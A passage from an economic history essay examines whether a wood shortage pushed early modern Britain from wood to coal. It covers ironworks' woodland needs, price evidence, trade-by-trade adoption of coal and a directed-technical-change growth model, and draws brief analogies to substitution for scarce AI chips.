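Woodland area does not show how much fuel people could get, so Warde compiled estimates of wood supply and demand across Europe between about 1450 and 1850. He concluded that local shortages occurred, but that a general one was not plausible before the later eighteenth century. Comparing totals is a good way to rule out a general shortage, though it cannot show whether a given town had enough to burn. Genuine shortages had appeared by the Napoleonic Wars. Foresters largely ended them during the nineteenth century by managing woods more scientifically, which caused serious conflict with the people who had used those woods. Much of Europe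 thus responded to real shortages by growing more wood, which counts against the view that scarcity drove Britain to coal.

Historians once believed that English iron output fell in the seventeenth century because ironmaking, the trade that depended most on wood, had exhausted its charcoal. In the late 1950s Michael Flinn traced this belief to a single, grossly inflated count of ironworks from 1612, which made later, accurate counts look like evidence of a collapse. The count was made by Simon Sturtevant, who was promoting his own patent for smelting with coal.

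Flinn counted the furnaces listed in a standard history of the industry at different dates and multiplied by an average output per furnace. His totals showed no decline. In a 1973 article on the charcoal iron industry and its fuel, George Hammersley confirmed this result with more information and collected figures on how much wood ironworks needed for each ton of iron. Two later historians also confirmed Flinn's result. In the University of Toronto's *Bibliographic Appendix on Coal and Iron*, the historian John Munro calls Hammersley's article "the most effective challenge to Nef".

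King criticizes these estimates because they depend on the average output the historian chooses. He worked instead from the recorded output of individual forges, where workers turned the furnaces' metal into bars. He calculated that bar iron output grew rapidly from 1540 to 1620, when it peaked at about 18,500 tons, and did not grow rapidly again until after 1785. King also rejects the claim that the industry moved to remote districts in search of fuel, because the supposedly remote furnaces stood where ships could land good ore from Furness, in the north-west.

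The counts show that the iron industry did not collapse for lack of charcoal, but they do not show that charcoal was cheap. Growth paused for more than a century and a half, which is roughly what we would expect if ironmasters could maintain their fuel supply but could not afford to expand it. Cheaper foreign iron could also have caused the pause.

Robert Allen used prices to examine this question in "Was there a timber crisis in early modern Europe?" (2003). A national shortage should make wood more expensive relative to other goods in many towns, while a shortage caused by one city outgrowing its local supply should raise the price mainly in that city. Allen concluded that London was a bottleneck but the country as a whole was not short of wood.

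Prices are also incomplete evidence because they cover only wood that was sold. Warde, who surveyed the firewood data, stresses its limitations and the importance of local labour markets. Farm labourers with little paid work in winter had time to gather sticks for free, while a nailer with steady work was better off buying coal. Villages with the same fuel prices could therefore burn different fuels.

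### The woodland behind one ironworks

In 1589 John Thornton and John Crosse built Coity Furnace and Coychurch Forge in South Wales, and agreed to buy 3,000 cords of wood a year for them. A cord is a stack, generally eight feet long, four feet high and four feet wide. King reckons that this would have made about 250 tons of pig iron, the brittle metal that runs out of a blast furnace, and 175 tons of bar iron from that. Conservation Handbooks' *Wood as a fuel*, a guide for people who manage woodland today, cites an old rule that an acre of coppice yields one cord a year. So the works needed

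$$\frac{3{,}000 \text{ cords a year}}{1 \text{ cord per acre a year}} = 3{,}000 \text{ acres}$$

On a fourteen-year cycle, the woodmen would have cut a fourteenth of the woodland each winter, about 214 acres, and taken fourteen cords from each acre. They would have returned in 1603 to the plot they cut in 1589. If they kept to the cycle, the furnace could run indefinitely.

Published estimates are higher. The Historical Metallurgy Society gives 4,000 to 5,000 acres for a furnace and forge in the Weald in the mid-seventeenth century, and 13,000 for one in the Forest of Dean, where the furnaces were unusually large. Part of the gap may come from the one-cord rule, which applies to a fully stocked and well-managed wood. If the Wealden works burned about as much wood as Coity, their coppices yielded only 0.6 to 0.75 cords an acre. King treats a figure like Coity's as a minimum, because an ironmaster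 might have bought extra wood elsewhere.

The Coity figures come to about 17 acres of woodland for each ton of bar iron made in a year. At the peak of 18,500 tons, the whole industry would have needed some 317,000 acres, or about 530,000 at the lowest of the Wealden yields. England and Wales cover about 37 million acres, and if a tenth of that was woodland, the iron trade needed roughly 9% to 14% of the woodland. Other trades and every household wanted wood too, but ironmasters could hardly have stripped the country of its woodland in 1620.

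By 1806, British furnaces were making around 250,000 tons of pig iron a year, nearly all of it with coke. At Coity's rate of 12 acres for each ton of pig iron, including the wood for forging it into bars, making that much with charcoal would have taken 3 million acres, about four-fifths of all the woodland in England and Wales. The charcoal iron industry could have continued at its old size indefinitely, but it could not have grown to the output of 1806.

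The ironmaster's more immediate problem was distance. If a share $f$ of the land around a works is coppice, and each acre yields $y$ cords a year, then a works that burns $Q$ cords has to draw on a circle with a radius, in miles, of

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{Q}{640\,\pi f y}}$$

where 640 is the number of acres in a square mile. With $Q$ at 3,000, $f$ at a tenth and $y$ at one cord, the radius is just under four miles. For the 13,000 acres in Dean, under the same assumptions, it's about eight. To double its output, a works has to reach about 41% further in every direction, and the average load travels that much further too. A second works nearby makes things worse for both. When a coal owner sank another shaft close by, the distance to the customer hardly changed.

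### When growing firewood paid

The number of acres under coppice was not fixed. A landowner could fell a wood, pull out the stumps and let the land to a farmer, so there was only as much coppice as owners found worth keeping. Suppose an acre yields $V$ cords after $T$ years, and each cord leaves the owner $n$ shillings after he has paid for cutting and carriage. He has to wait $T$ years for the money, so at an annual interest rate $i$ the wood is worth the same to him as a yearly rent of

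$$R = \frac{i\,nV}{(1+i)^{T}-1}$$

If an acre yields fourteen cords after fourteen years and interest is 5%, $R$ is about $0.71n$. The owner keeps the wood if $R$ is more than the rent a farmer would pay. If that rent is 4 shillings an acre, the owner has to net about 5.6 shillings a cord.

The cost of carting then limits how far from the buyer coppice can be grown profitably. In an invented example, a cord sells for 10 shillings in town and costs 2 shillings to cut and half a shilling a mile to cart. Coppice pays out to nearly five miles, and beyond that the land earns more under crops. If food becomes more expensive and the farm rent rises to 6 shillings, coppice doesn't pay at any distance unless the price of wood rises too. To keep coppice profitable out to the same distance, buyers have to offer nearly 13 shillings a cord.

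Warde's explanation is roughly that owners cleared woods because farmland brought in more rent, and that they cleared most when food prices were rising. The remaining woods had to bring in as much as farmland, so rising farm rents pushed up the price of wood. A coal mine took little land from farming and brought in a far higher rent than a field. Population growth therefore made firewood more expensive in two ways, since more people wanted fuel and more people wanted bread grown on the same land, and both could happen without anybody burning the forests.

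The switch to coal can also cause a shortage of wood. If coal reaches the town and buyers will no longer pay more than 7 shillings for a cord of wood, the owner of a coppice has at most 5 shillings left after cutting. He needs 5.6 even if his wood is at the edge of the town, so he grubs up the coppice or lets it grow into timber. An observer twenty years later would see cleared woods, little firewood for sale and everybody burning coal, and might easily conclude that the shortage of wood had come first.

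Steinmueller (2013), in *The pre-industrial energy crisis and resource scarcity as a source of transition*, applies this reasoning to the supposed timber famine of the eighteenth century. He finds that growing wood for industrial fuel was an economically sustainable use of land. Reports of a shortage may therefore have come from people with an interest in coal, or from places where owners had given up fuel woods because coal had taken the market. He still considers Britain's own longer-term supply of wood for industry problematic, so his argument doesn't imply that Britain could have done without coal. He draws the lesson for today's energy policy that opportunity may motivate people more than crisis does.

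The history of the woods gives this some support. The Historical Metallurgy Society dates the peak in the use of wood fuels to as late as the threshold of the Industrial Revolution. After that, some owners thinned their coppices so that the best poles could grow into timber, and others dug out stumps that were centuries old. Owners kept their woods where the wood still had buyers. Woods survived in mining districts such as south Yorkshire and the west Midlands because the pits needed props, rails and wagons. In north Hampshire, which has no coalfield, the coppice trades lasted almost unchanged for over a thousand years. The study *Woodland Management in Hampshire, 900 to 1815* (2011) describes an intensively managed woodland that prospered there between 1750 and 1870, well into the age of coal.

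But clearance after coal arrived cannot account for dear firewood before most people burned coal, and in London there is good evidence of that.

### Which kind of scarcity there was

Dyer gives the most striking figures for the case that wood ran short. The price of firewood was steady until the 1540s, then rose fourfold in forty years and tenfold by the 1620s. Charcoal had risen sixfold by the 1660s. Prices in general roughly tripled in England between the 1540s and the 1620s, so firewood became a little over three times as expensive relative to other things. People who made doubtful complaints of shortage had an interest to serve, but that can't easily explain a threefold rise in the real price of firewood.

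Firewood prices rose from a very low base, according to *Forests and Woodlands*, and there was no national price. Most of the price was transport, so a firewood price series shows what particular buyers paid in particular places. Warde agrees that where the two fuels competed, as in London, wood prices clearly rose faster than coal prices in the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries. Coal was the cheaper fuel in London by the 1580s.

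Charcoal's price rose less than firewood's, and over a longer period, which may help explain why firewood became more expensive. Making a ton of charcoal takes several tons of wood, so if standing wood had become scarce, charcoal should have risen at least as much as firewood. But charcoal is far lighter than the wood used to make it, so carriers could bring it from further away for the same money. The pattern suggests a shortage of wood near the city more than a national one. Dyer's two sets of prices may come from different buyers, though, so this evidence is weak at best.

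Expensive firewood in London explains only part of the change. The mines of the north-east, which supplied London by sea, produced about half of English and Welsh coal throughout the period from 1560 to 1700. Output from other mines must therefore have grown about as fast, and much of that coal went to people who lived near a pit and could buy it cheaply whatever Londoners paid for wood.

Britain's supply of firewood was still growing when coal overtook it. Ironmasters, whom people at the time blamed most, needed a modest share of the woodland and had good reason to let it regrow. No national measurement supports the claim that Britain had used up its wood.

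The claim that firewood could not keep pace with demand is much better supported. A supply that grows by 0.1% a year grows by about 17% in 160 years, while on Nef's figures the population nearly doubled between the early 1530s and the 1690s. Without coal, each person would have had around two-fifths less firewood by the 1690s. Landowners could have grown more wood, but only by taking land from food production when there were more people to feed.

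Warde's estimate that replacing coal with wood in 1800 would have taken all of England amounts to multiplying the wooded tenth of the country by the ratio of coal to firewood. By the same method, replacing coal would have taken roughly another tenth of the country around 1670, when coal and firewood supplied equal energy, and another quarter in 1760. This is crude, because hedgerows supplied much of the firewood, but it shows when land became a serious limit. Landowners in 1670 could conceivably have found the extra tenth if buyers had paid enough for the wood, but by 1800 replacing coal would have left no land for growing food.

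For Britain as a whole, wood was scarce only in the sense that its supply could not be expanded, which showed up early in London as a high price. This was not a timber famine. Land also became an absolute limit only after most people had changed fuels, so it cannot have caused the change. With wood alone, Britain could probably have gone on heating itself much as it did in 1600, with more expensive fires in the towns, but it needed coal to support the population and industry of 1800.

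## How long coal took to replace wood, trade by trade

Measured by firewood use, the change from wood to coal was slow. People in England and Wales burned slightly more firewood in the 1750s than in the 1560s. By the 1850s they burned about a tenth as much, according to figures in Wrigley's VoxEU article.

The change from wood to coal looks much faster in Pacific Standard's *Peak Wood Forges an Industrial Revolution*, a popular account that concentrates on iron. English ironworks made 19,000 tons of iron in 1750 and 250,000 tons fifty years later, after the Darby family had learned to smelt with coke. Whether the change was rapid therefore depends on the trade. Some trades burned coal in the thirteenth century, but ironmasters were still learning to make wrought iron with it in the 1780s.

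### Salt and lime

Coal was easiest to use where its smoke could not spoil the product. Salt makers' metal pans kept the fumes out, and a little sulphur does not harm mortar, so salt makers and lime burners could both burn raw coal. *The Triumvirate* (2021), a history of coal, iron and steam, cites evidence that they did so as early as the thirteenth century. Nesta's *What the history of energy tells us about the age of renewables* notes that low-grade coal went to salt makers and better coal to glassmakers.

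Boiling salt over coal instead of wood was one of the easiest substitutions, but it took about four hundred years to spread, largely because of price. Coal-boiled salt replaced imported salt only by the end of the seventeenth century. Allen (2010), in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, finds that by 1580 heat from charcoal cost twice as much in London as heat from coal, and that the coal trade took off at about that time. Measured from the first success in each trade, salt took longer to switch to coal than iron did, although iron was a far harder problem.

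### Homes

Coal was harder to use at home because the family lived in the same room as the fire. A medieval hall had its fire on a low hearth in the middle of the floor, and the smoke drifted out through a hole in the roof. For coal, builders had to enclose the fire to keep it hot, raise the coal on a grate so that air could come up through it, and build a tall, narrow flue. Hot gas is lighter than cold air, so it rises through the flue and draws fresh air through the grate. The wide flue that suited a wood fire also let in cool air from the room, which weakened the draught.

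Builders worked out the design by trial and error, without new science. They had to find how big to make the fireplace, how much to narrow the flue, and how to connect several fireplaces to one chimney without smoke passing between rooms. Nobody could patent the taper of a chimney, so nobody could earn back the cost of experiments. Instead, builders tried out changes on houses they were already building to sell and copied whatever worked, a process Allen calls "collective invention".

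Flues improved faster where more houses were being built, because each new house was a chance to try a different design. London grew by about 300,000 people in the seventeenth century. At six people to a house, it needed around 50,000 more houses, or ten a week. Towns on the coalfields had cheaper coal, but Allen thinks they built too few houses to experiment on that scale. His account of the experiments is partly inference, because the Great Fire of 1666 destroyed most of the evidence. It does fit the dates, since people noticed chimneys going up across the countryside in the late sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when southern England began to buy coal in quantity.

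Homes, the largest users, took roughly a century to change from wood to coal, judging by the time between about 1580, when coal had become much cheaper, and the 1670s, when it had overtaken firewood nationally. The change required investment in ships as well as buildings. By the end of the seventeenth century, according to VoxEU, the coal trade from the Tyne to London took up roughly half the tonnage of the merchant fleet.

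### Glass and malt

Glassmakers and maltsters both had to keep smoke off their product, but they did it in different ways. Soot and sulphur discolour molten glass, so glassmakers kept the glass in clay pots, away from the fuel, and later covered the pots. A cover also keeps out some of the heat, so the furnace has to burn hotter and the pot has to withstand the higher temperature.

Glassmakers needed heat-resistant fireclay to switch to coal. King (2003), in *The Iron Trade in England and Wales 1500-1815*, reports that the glass industry at Stourbridge, in the West Midlands, was using it by 1610. The manor court at nearby Amblecote had forbidden outsiders to dig its clay as early as 1566. Ironmasters later bought the clay too. In 1720 the Coalbrookdale ironworks in Shropshire took five tons of Stourbridge clay from a glassmaker.

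Glassmakers seem to have switched from wood to coal within a few years of 1611, but we can't tell how fast they would have switched by choice, because wood fuel was banned in 1615. Coal did save money in the long run. Allen notes that English plate-glass makers copied a French process in the late eighteenth century and spent a sixth as much on fuel as the French did.

Maltsters dried sprouted barley by passing hot gas through it, so they couldn't easily put a barrier between the gas and the grain. Instead, they cleaned the coal by baking it into coke. Soft Machines dates the use of coke for drying malt to the middle of the seventeenth century.

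### Abraham Darby's pots

Ironmasters eventually needed both methods. The fuel in a blast furnace has to touch the ore, so they needed a cleaner fuel. Coke was already available, and according to Pacific Standard, Abraham Darby remembered it from his apprenticeship to a malt maker. But he was not the first to try it on iron. Shadrach Fox smelted with coal at Coalbrookdale in the 1690s, and cast shot for the government, until his furnace blew up in about 1700. Fox and his brother tried again at nearby Wombridge, but that furnace worked for only one campaign. Fox could not pay his debts and left the country, apparently for Russia. Another early coke furnace, at Cleator in Cumberland, switched to charcoal in 1699.

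Darby took over the derelict furnace at Coalbrookdale in the autumn of 1708 and was smelting with coke there in 1709. King attributes Darby's success to combining coke iron, which others had made before him, with a type of remelting furnace that Sir Clement Clerke had invented and Darby's own method of casting pots in damp sand. This method let him reuse his patterns and make the pots thinner. Each pot took less iron and labour, so he could undercut his rivals. He patented the casting method but not coke smelting.

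Coke iron contains more silicon than charcoal iron, which makes it good for casting but harder to turn into bar iron, the tough, workable metal that smiths needed for nails, tools and horseshoes. Most iron went into bars, so Darby's coke iron suited only a small part of the trade. A few other coke furnaces followed in the 1720s, almost all for castings.

They performed poorly at first. In the 1720s each of the two Coalbrookdale furnaces made about 200 tons of iron a year, while a charcoal furnace typically made 400 to 500. King calculates that in 1723 and 1724 they burned about 18 tons of coal for each ton of iron. By 1737–8 they needed about 8.5 tons, and from 1755 the new furnaces at nearby Horsehay needed about 5.4. Much of the early trouble came from a lack of water to drive the bellows. The stream was too small, and output rose after the company installed a horse-driven pump to return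 water to the pool.

### Why forges waited until the 1750s

Some older explanations for why forges took so long to adopt coke iron were that the Darbys kept their method secret or that only the local coal would work. Charles Hyde, an economic historian writing in the 1970s, rejected both. He argued that coke iron cost too much to make and refine, because furnaces used too much coal and forges then used too much charcoal. He tested this on an efficient Yorkshire forge at Colnbridge, which made bar iron from charcoal iron for £14.39 a ton. Hyde estimated that bar iron made from coke iron would have cost £16.28 a ton, even if coke iron had been the same price as charcoal iron.

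We can work out from this how cheap coke iron had to be. The forge would have used 1.41 tons of it for each ton of bars, and charcoal iron cost about £5.98 a ton, so the price at which the two were equally good was

$$p^{*} = 5.98 - \frac{16.28 - 14.39}{1.41} \approx 4.64$$

Coke iron therefore had to be about £1.34 a ton cheaper for the forge to gain by using it, and in the 1720s it was not. But King calculates that Coalbrookdale made iron for £3.51 a ton in the year to June 1738, so Hyde's argument can't easily explain the delay over the next fifteen years.

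King (2011), in *The choice of fuel in the eighteenth‐century iron industry*, used the Coalbrookdale company's accounts to confirm Hyde's costs for smelting, but not for making bars. Hyde had relied on data from the company's forge, which was tiny and badly run. In the 1730s it made about twenty tons of bars a year and lost almost £3 on each ton. The Knight family's forges in the nearby Stour valley used coke iron after 1755, and figures compiled by the historian L. Ince put the extra cost of using it there at only £0.31 to £0.56 per ton of bars. Coke iron only had to be about seven shillings a ton cheaper to be worth using, much less than Hyde's figures imply.

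King's explanation is that nobody had much reason to change. In 1738 Coalbrookdale sold its iron for about £7.50 a ton, while the Stour forges paid an average of £6.64 for theirs between 1731 and 1738. The company made another £2.75 a ton by casting the iron into pots itself. Forges could get all the charcoal iron they wanted, Russian bar iron was coming into the country, and prices were falling.

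Then the price of iron recovered. Sweden, Britain's main foreign supplier, limited its iron production in 1747. The navy paid £12 15s. a ton for Stockholm iron in 1746 and £18 10s. in 1752, a rise of 45%. In 1754 Darby's son, also called Abraham, leased the land at Horsehay for the first coke furnace built mainly to supply forges. His widow later wrote that he had sent some of his iron to a forge without telling anyone how he had made it, and that it was approved there. The Knights' accounts record a purchase of six tons at about that time. King leaves open whether there was also a technical improvement in the early 1750s.

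For 25 years, from the 1720s until the 1750s, English forges ignored a usable substitute for charcoal. They would hardly have done so if expensive charcoal had been a serious problem for them. This is evidence against the account given by Nef and T. S. Ashton, another early historian of the subject. A University of Toronto lecture describes that account, in which English ironmasters turned to coal to escape the "tyranny of wood and water". The forges finally switched because the price of foreign iron rose, which made it worth producing more at home.

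### Fuel in the cost of iron, and the survival of charcoal

Fuel was the largest cost in smelting. Based on King's yearly figures, coal made up about 56% of the cost of Coalbrookdale iron between 1718 and 1738, or £2.76 out of roughly £4.92 a ton. At that share, halving the price of fuel would cut the cost of the iron by about 28%.

In the Stour valley in the mid-1720s, bar iron cost £17.31 a ton to make. Charcoal for the forge was £3.15 of that, or 18%, and iron from the furnace was £11.74. Making the furnace iron had also taken fuel. If fuel accounted for half the price of that iron, then fuel made up about 52% of the total cost of the finished bar. A forge owner who looked only at his charcoal bill would have underestimated how much cheap coal could save him.

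Once forges began buying coke iron, furnace owners built coke furnaces fairly quickly. They built ten in the late 1750s, eight of them in Shropshire. There were about 50 in 1788, and by 1796 almost 90 of the 104 furnaces in England and Wales used coke. Iron output rose by about 2.7% a year from the early 1750s to 1788, and by nearly 8% a year from then until 1805. The later growth was rapid for the time, but it began nearly eighty years after Darby's first success.

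Some charcoal furnaces stayed open long after coke became cheaper. In Furness they still made the best iron from the rich local ores, and the last one changed to coke in about 1920. Owners in the Forest of Dean began to change only after 1800. The switch to coke also helped charcoal survive in the forges, because each charcoal furnace that closed left more charcoal for making bars in the old way. Allen notes a similar effect more generally, where improvements to an old technology prolonged its life and slowed the change to a new one.

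### Wrought iron without charcoal

Forges had used charcoal to refine iron as well as to heat it. Pig iron is brittle mainly because of its carbon, which workers burned out in an open charcoal hearth. Coal would have added sulphur to the iron there. To switch to coal, ironmasters copied the glassmakers and used reverberatory furnaces, which kept the fuel away from the metal.

Ironmakers took about sixty years to learn to refine pig iron with coal instead of charcoal. One group tried in the 1720s and gave up because the process wasted too much metal. In the 1760s the brothers John and Charles Wood patented a process of heating broken-up iron in clay pots, which needed three heatings. John Wright and Richard Jesson simplified it in 1773 by using coke, but probably nobody outside their own works used their version until about 1785.

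Henry Cort's process, patented in 1783 and 1784, made bar iron without the pots. His workers melted the iron in the furnace, stirred it with a rod, which gave puddling its name, and then squeezed the hot lump through grooved rollers to make bars. Cort demonstrated the process around the country, but few ironmasters wanted a licence. In trials in the autumn of 1784, puddling took 30.7 hundredweight of pig iron (a hundredweight is a twentieth of a ton) to make a ton of bars, while the pot method took 29.5 at Ketley in Shropshire that December. On King's evidence, puddling saved no metal at that stage, and Cort wanted a royalty of fifteen shillings a ton.

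In 1787 Richard Crawshay, at Cyfarthfa in South Wales, agreed to pay Henry Cort a royalty of ten shillings a ton to use his process for making bar iron with coal. Crawshay was making 15 tons of bars a week that June and perhaps 80 a week in the early 1790s. A list of ironworks from 1790 suggests that only his works and Cort's own were using the process, though others may have been. Most of the trade adopted it as the patents expired in the late 1790s. By then it wasted less metal, and Horsehay needed only 26.3 hundredweight of pig iron for each ton of bars between 1799 and 1807. The process took fifteen to twenty years to come into general use, far less than coke smelting, partly because ironmasters already knew they could sell the iron.

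### Pumping water out of coal mines

Newcomen's engine of 1712 drained mines and did not replace wood. Coal mines flooded because growing demand for coal had pushed miners below the shallow seams, to depths where water collected. A suction pump can lift water only about thirty feet.

Unlike the other changes, this one needed new science. In the seventeenth century Galileo suspected that air has weight, his secretary Evangelista Torricelli measured it, and the French inventor Denis Papin found that condensing steam in a cylinder leaves a vacuum. Newcomen filled a cylinder with steam and sprayed in cold water to condense it. The weight of the atmosphere then pushed the piston down, and a beam connected to the piston raised the pump rod in the mine.

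The spray also cooled the cylinder, so the next charge of steam had to reheat it. In 1727 an engine burned 44 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, according to Allen, converting only about half a percent of the coal's heat into work. A ten-horsepower engine running all day burned nearly five tons. At a coal mine this hardly mattered, because the owner could burn refuse coal that, as the engineer John Desaguliers wrote in 1744, "would not otherwise be sold". Elsewhere the fuel was usually too expensive. Cornish tin and copper mines had to bring in their coal, and *Wood to coal* credits James Watt, who worked on an engine for them, with cutting fuel use to a quarter.

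By 1847, 135 years after Newcomen's first engine, the best engines needed 3 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. At that rate, a ten-horsepower engine would have burned about a third of a ton a day and could have run profitably almost anywhere.

Advances in coal, iron and steam power also reinforced one another. Founders began casting engine cylinders in iron in the early 1720s, which gave the coke furnaces a new market. In 1744 Coalbrookdale bought a steam engine to pump water for its bellows, and in 1776 John Wilkinson used one to blow air straight into a furnace.

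### Turning the dates into a forecast

| Use | Main obstacle | First known success | General use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lime and salt | Hardly any | Thirteenth century | Seventeenth century |
| Homes | Smoke and a weak draught | Sixteenth century | Late seventeenth century |
| Glass | Soot and sulphur in the melt | About 1610 | Seventeenth century, after the ban on wood |
| Malt | Taste of smoke | Mid-seventeenth century | Probably by about 1700 |
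| Smelting iron | Impurities; later, lack of demand from forges | 1690s, lasting from 1709 | 1790s |
| Refining iron into bars | Sulphur, and waste of metal | 1760s; puddling 1784 | About 1800 |
| Steam power | Very high fuel use | 1712, at mines | 1830s |

The trades with the fewest technical problems switched to coal first, without new science. The iron trade switched much later. Forges did not buy coke iron in quantity until a century after coke was first used for malt. Allen (2012), in *Backward into the future*, concludes that path-breaking technologies take a long time to mature, and suggests that this may also apply to the next energy transition.

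That is true of coal, but part of the time was spent waiting for prices to change rather than improving anything. Salt makers waited for wood to become expensive, and the forges waited for the price of iron to rise. The lags are more alike if we count from when the new method became clearly profitable. Homes took about a century after 1580, and furnace owners about forty years after the mid-1750s. So the date when a substitute becomes profitable is a better starting point than the date when somebody first gets it to work.

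After that, the speed depended on how often people could experiment and on what else they had to build. Londoners built several houses a week, which gave them far more chances to experiment than ironmakers had. Before 1755 there were only a handful of coke furnaces, and a furnace could run for three years before its owner rebuilt it. Coal also required chimneys, ships, pumps and, inland, canals. A similar list of what else companies must build or change would help forecast how quickly they can replace a scarce AI input. It would cover, for example, whether engineers have to rewrite a company's software for a different chip and whether a gas turbine needs a new pipeline before it can run.

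The century Britain spent adjusting chimneys tells us little about how long better algorithms will take, because an AI developer can finish a training run within months and test smaller changes much faster. The coal timeline may be a somewhat better guide to power stations and chip factories, which still take years to build. Even there, nobody looking at Darby's furnace in 1709 could have predicted the 1754 date, which depended on Russian exports and on a Swedish decision to make less iron.

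## Whether dear wood steered invention towards coal

English forges took up coke iron only when prices made it worth buying, so prices influenced when people adopted an invention. Nef argued that expensive wood also led people to make the inventions. If he was right, a Britain with more wood would have industrialised later, or possibly not at all.

Nobody can observe what Britain would have invented if wood had stayed cheap, but economists can model it. The most developed attempt uses the theory of directed technical change, which holds that prices and market sizes influence what people invent.

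### Price and market size

Suppose a craftsman can design either a better wood-fired kiln or a better coal-fired one. His earnings depend on the price and quantity of the goods people make in such kilns. If wood is scarce, wood-fired goods are expensive, so a kiln that makes them is worth more to its owner. Economists call this the price effect, and it gives the craftsman a reason to improve the kiln that burns the scarce fuel. But when wood is scarce, people also make fewer wood-fired goods and need fewer kilns for them. This market-size effect gives him a reason to improve the kiln that burns the plentiful fuel.

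The elasticity of substitution decides which effect is stronger. Let $y$ be the output of wood-fired goods divided by the output of coal-fired goods. If the elasticity between the two kinds of goods is a constant $\sigma$, then

$$\frac{\text{spending on wood-fired goods}}{\text{spending on coal-fired goods}} = \Gamma\, y^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

where $\Gamma$ is a constant that reflects how much buyers value wood-fired goods. Suppose a shortage of wood cuts $y$ in half. With an elasticity of 4, the relative price of wood-fired goods rises by only 19%, which does not make up for the lost sales, and relative spending on them falls by about 41%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price quadruples and spending doubles. At exactly 1 the two effects cancel out.

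The craftsman works on equipment for the fuel that people spend more on, so expensive wood pushes him towards coal only if the elasticity of substitution between the two fuels is above 1. Below 1, a wood shortage should lead him to improve wood-burning equipment so that it gets more heat from each cord. A shortage of AI chips should likewise lead engineers to work on other chips if those can do the work nearly as well, and otherwise to concentrate on getting more out of the scarce ones.

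A new design also has to compete with existing ones, so if there are already many designs for wood-fired kilns, the next one will get a smaller share of the trade. The profit from a new wood design relative to a new coal design is therefore the spending ratio above, divided by the ratio of existing wood designs to existing coal designs.

### A model of Britain from 1560

Pezzey and colleagues apply this theory to Britain in the growth model that fixes the quantity of wood and the price of coal. One sector makes goods with wood and the other with coal, and both also use labour and machines. Workers move to whichever sector pays better. The model runs in twenty-year steps and a patent lasts for one step, so inventors consider only the next twenty years' profits. In this model, a given sum spent on research buys as many new machine designs in one sector as in the other. Earlier models assumed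 that coal technology was easier to improve, which made the switch to coal almost automatic.

As the population grows, each worker in the wood sector has less wood to work with, and wood becomes more expensive. Producers in the coal sector can buy as much coal as they like at the same price, so inventions are more productive there. If prices and the allocation of labour stay the same, 10% more machine designs raise the output of wood-fired goods by 10%. The same increase raises the output of coal-fired goods by about 15%, because producers buy extra coal to use with the new machines. Spending moves towards coal-fired goods, and inventors follow it. Eventually coal technology improves so much that wood becomes cheaper relative to coal again, even though wood's share of fuel keeps falling.

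To fit the model to British history, Pezzey and colleagues set energy's share of production costs at 25%, its estimated level in 1800, and the share of machines at 22.5%. Population grows as it did in reality. They then chose four other numbers to bring the model as close as possible to six facts:

- In 1560 wood cost twice as much as coal.
- In 1560 people used 30% as much coal as wood, measured by heat.
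- The price of wood doubled between 1560 and its peak.
- The energy used per unit of output doubled between 1560 and 1900.
- Output per head rose 5.4-fold between 1560 and 1900.
- Output per head had already doubled by 1800.

The model's best fit starts with five wood-using designs for every coal-using one. It matches the first five facts very well but misses the sixth, because growth starts too late. In the model, the wood sector's share of workers falls from 85% in 1560 to 4% in 1900, and coal use grows 250-fold, far less than the actual increase of about 700-fold. Because the model has four adjustable numbers and only six targets, matching most of them is fairly weak evidence that it is right.

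The researchers chose an elasticity of 4, close to an estimate for Sweden in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, rather than estimating it from British data. This elasticity is between wood-fired and coal-fired goods, and it implies a lower one, 1.75, between the fuels while the known designs stay the same. If wood doubles in price relative to coal, producers then cut their use of wood relative to coal to about 30% of its earlier level. But Swedes in 1900 could buy coal stoves, while Londoners in 1560 were still learning to build chimneys that drew properly. The model represents that lack of knowledge by starting with few coal designs, and it assumes that coal-fired goods could replace wood-fired ones just as easily in 1560 as in 1900.

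### Britain with more wood, dearer coal or fewer people

Once they had a baseline, Pezzey and colleagues changed one condition at a time and ran the model again.

| Change to the baseline | Result by 1900 |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much wood | Output per head starts nearly twice as high, then slowly falls; 73% of workers are still in the wood sector |
| Coal at twice the price | Growth is delayed, and coal use is even lower than with abundant wood |
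| Half as many coal designs in 1560 | Growth is delayed, and wood becomes more expensive than in the baseline |
| No population growth | Output per head hardly grows, and coal use rises very slowly |
| Elasticity of 4.2 | Output per head rises 16-fold and coal use 750-fold |
| Elasticity of 3.5 | Growth is delayed, and wood becomes more expensive than in the baseline |
| Ten times as much wood, no population growth and an elasticity of 4.2 | Output per head hardly grows, and coal use slowly declines |

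In the run with ten times as much wood, people are better off in 1560 but much worse off by 1900, because inventors have little reason to work on coal. This is the clearest support for the view that scarce wood steered invention towards coal. However, about a tenth of England and Wales was wooded, so ten times as much wood would have taken roughly all of the land. The run shows the direction of the effect, but not how much difference a more realistic amount of extra woodland would have made.

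The run without population growth is harder to interpret because it removes two effects at once. A growing population makes wood scarcer, but it also enlarges the market for every invention, so inventors produce more designs of both kinds. The abundant-wood run is a better test of scarcity because its population still grows as it did in reality.

Doubling the price of coal also delays growth. The model therefore gives no reason to prefer expensive wood over cheap coal as the explanation, because its inventors respond to the price of one relative to the other. Pezzey and colleagues present their result as partial support for Allen and Wrigley, who emphasise cheap coal, but also stress that an unlimited supply of coal would not have been enough if wood had not been scarce. A shortage of chips can therefore be expected to redirect invention in the same way only if producers can buy growing quantities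 of some substitute without driving up its price, as they could with coal.

The effect of the elasticity is confusing, partly because the researchers described it differently as they revised the paper. In the 2017 version, Pezzey and colleagues wrote that a higher elasticity widens the range of starting conditions that lead to stagnation. *Necessity is the mother of invention*, a seminar abstract for the same work, lists a higher elasticity among the changes that "would have greatly delayed" the Industrial Revolution. The December 2020 version repeats the claim about delay, but its model runs contradict that claim, since growth is faster at an elasticity of 4.2 than at 4, and slower at 3.5. In the abstract of the final 2021 article, Pezzey and colleagues say only that an industrial revolution is "not inevitable if intergood substitutability is high enough".

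That last statement agrees with the runs. Stagnation becomes possible in the model when the elasticity exceeds

$$\sigma^{*} = 1+\frac{1-\beta}{(1-\alpha-\beta)^{2}} = 1+\frac{0.775}{0.525^{2}} \approx 3.81$$

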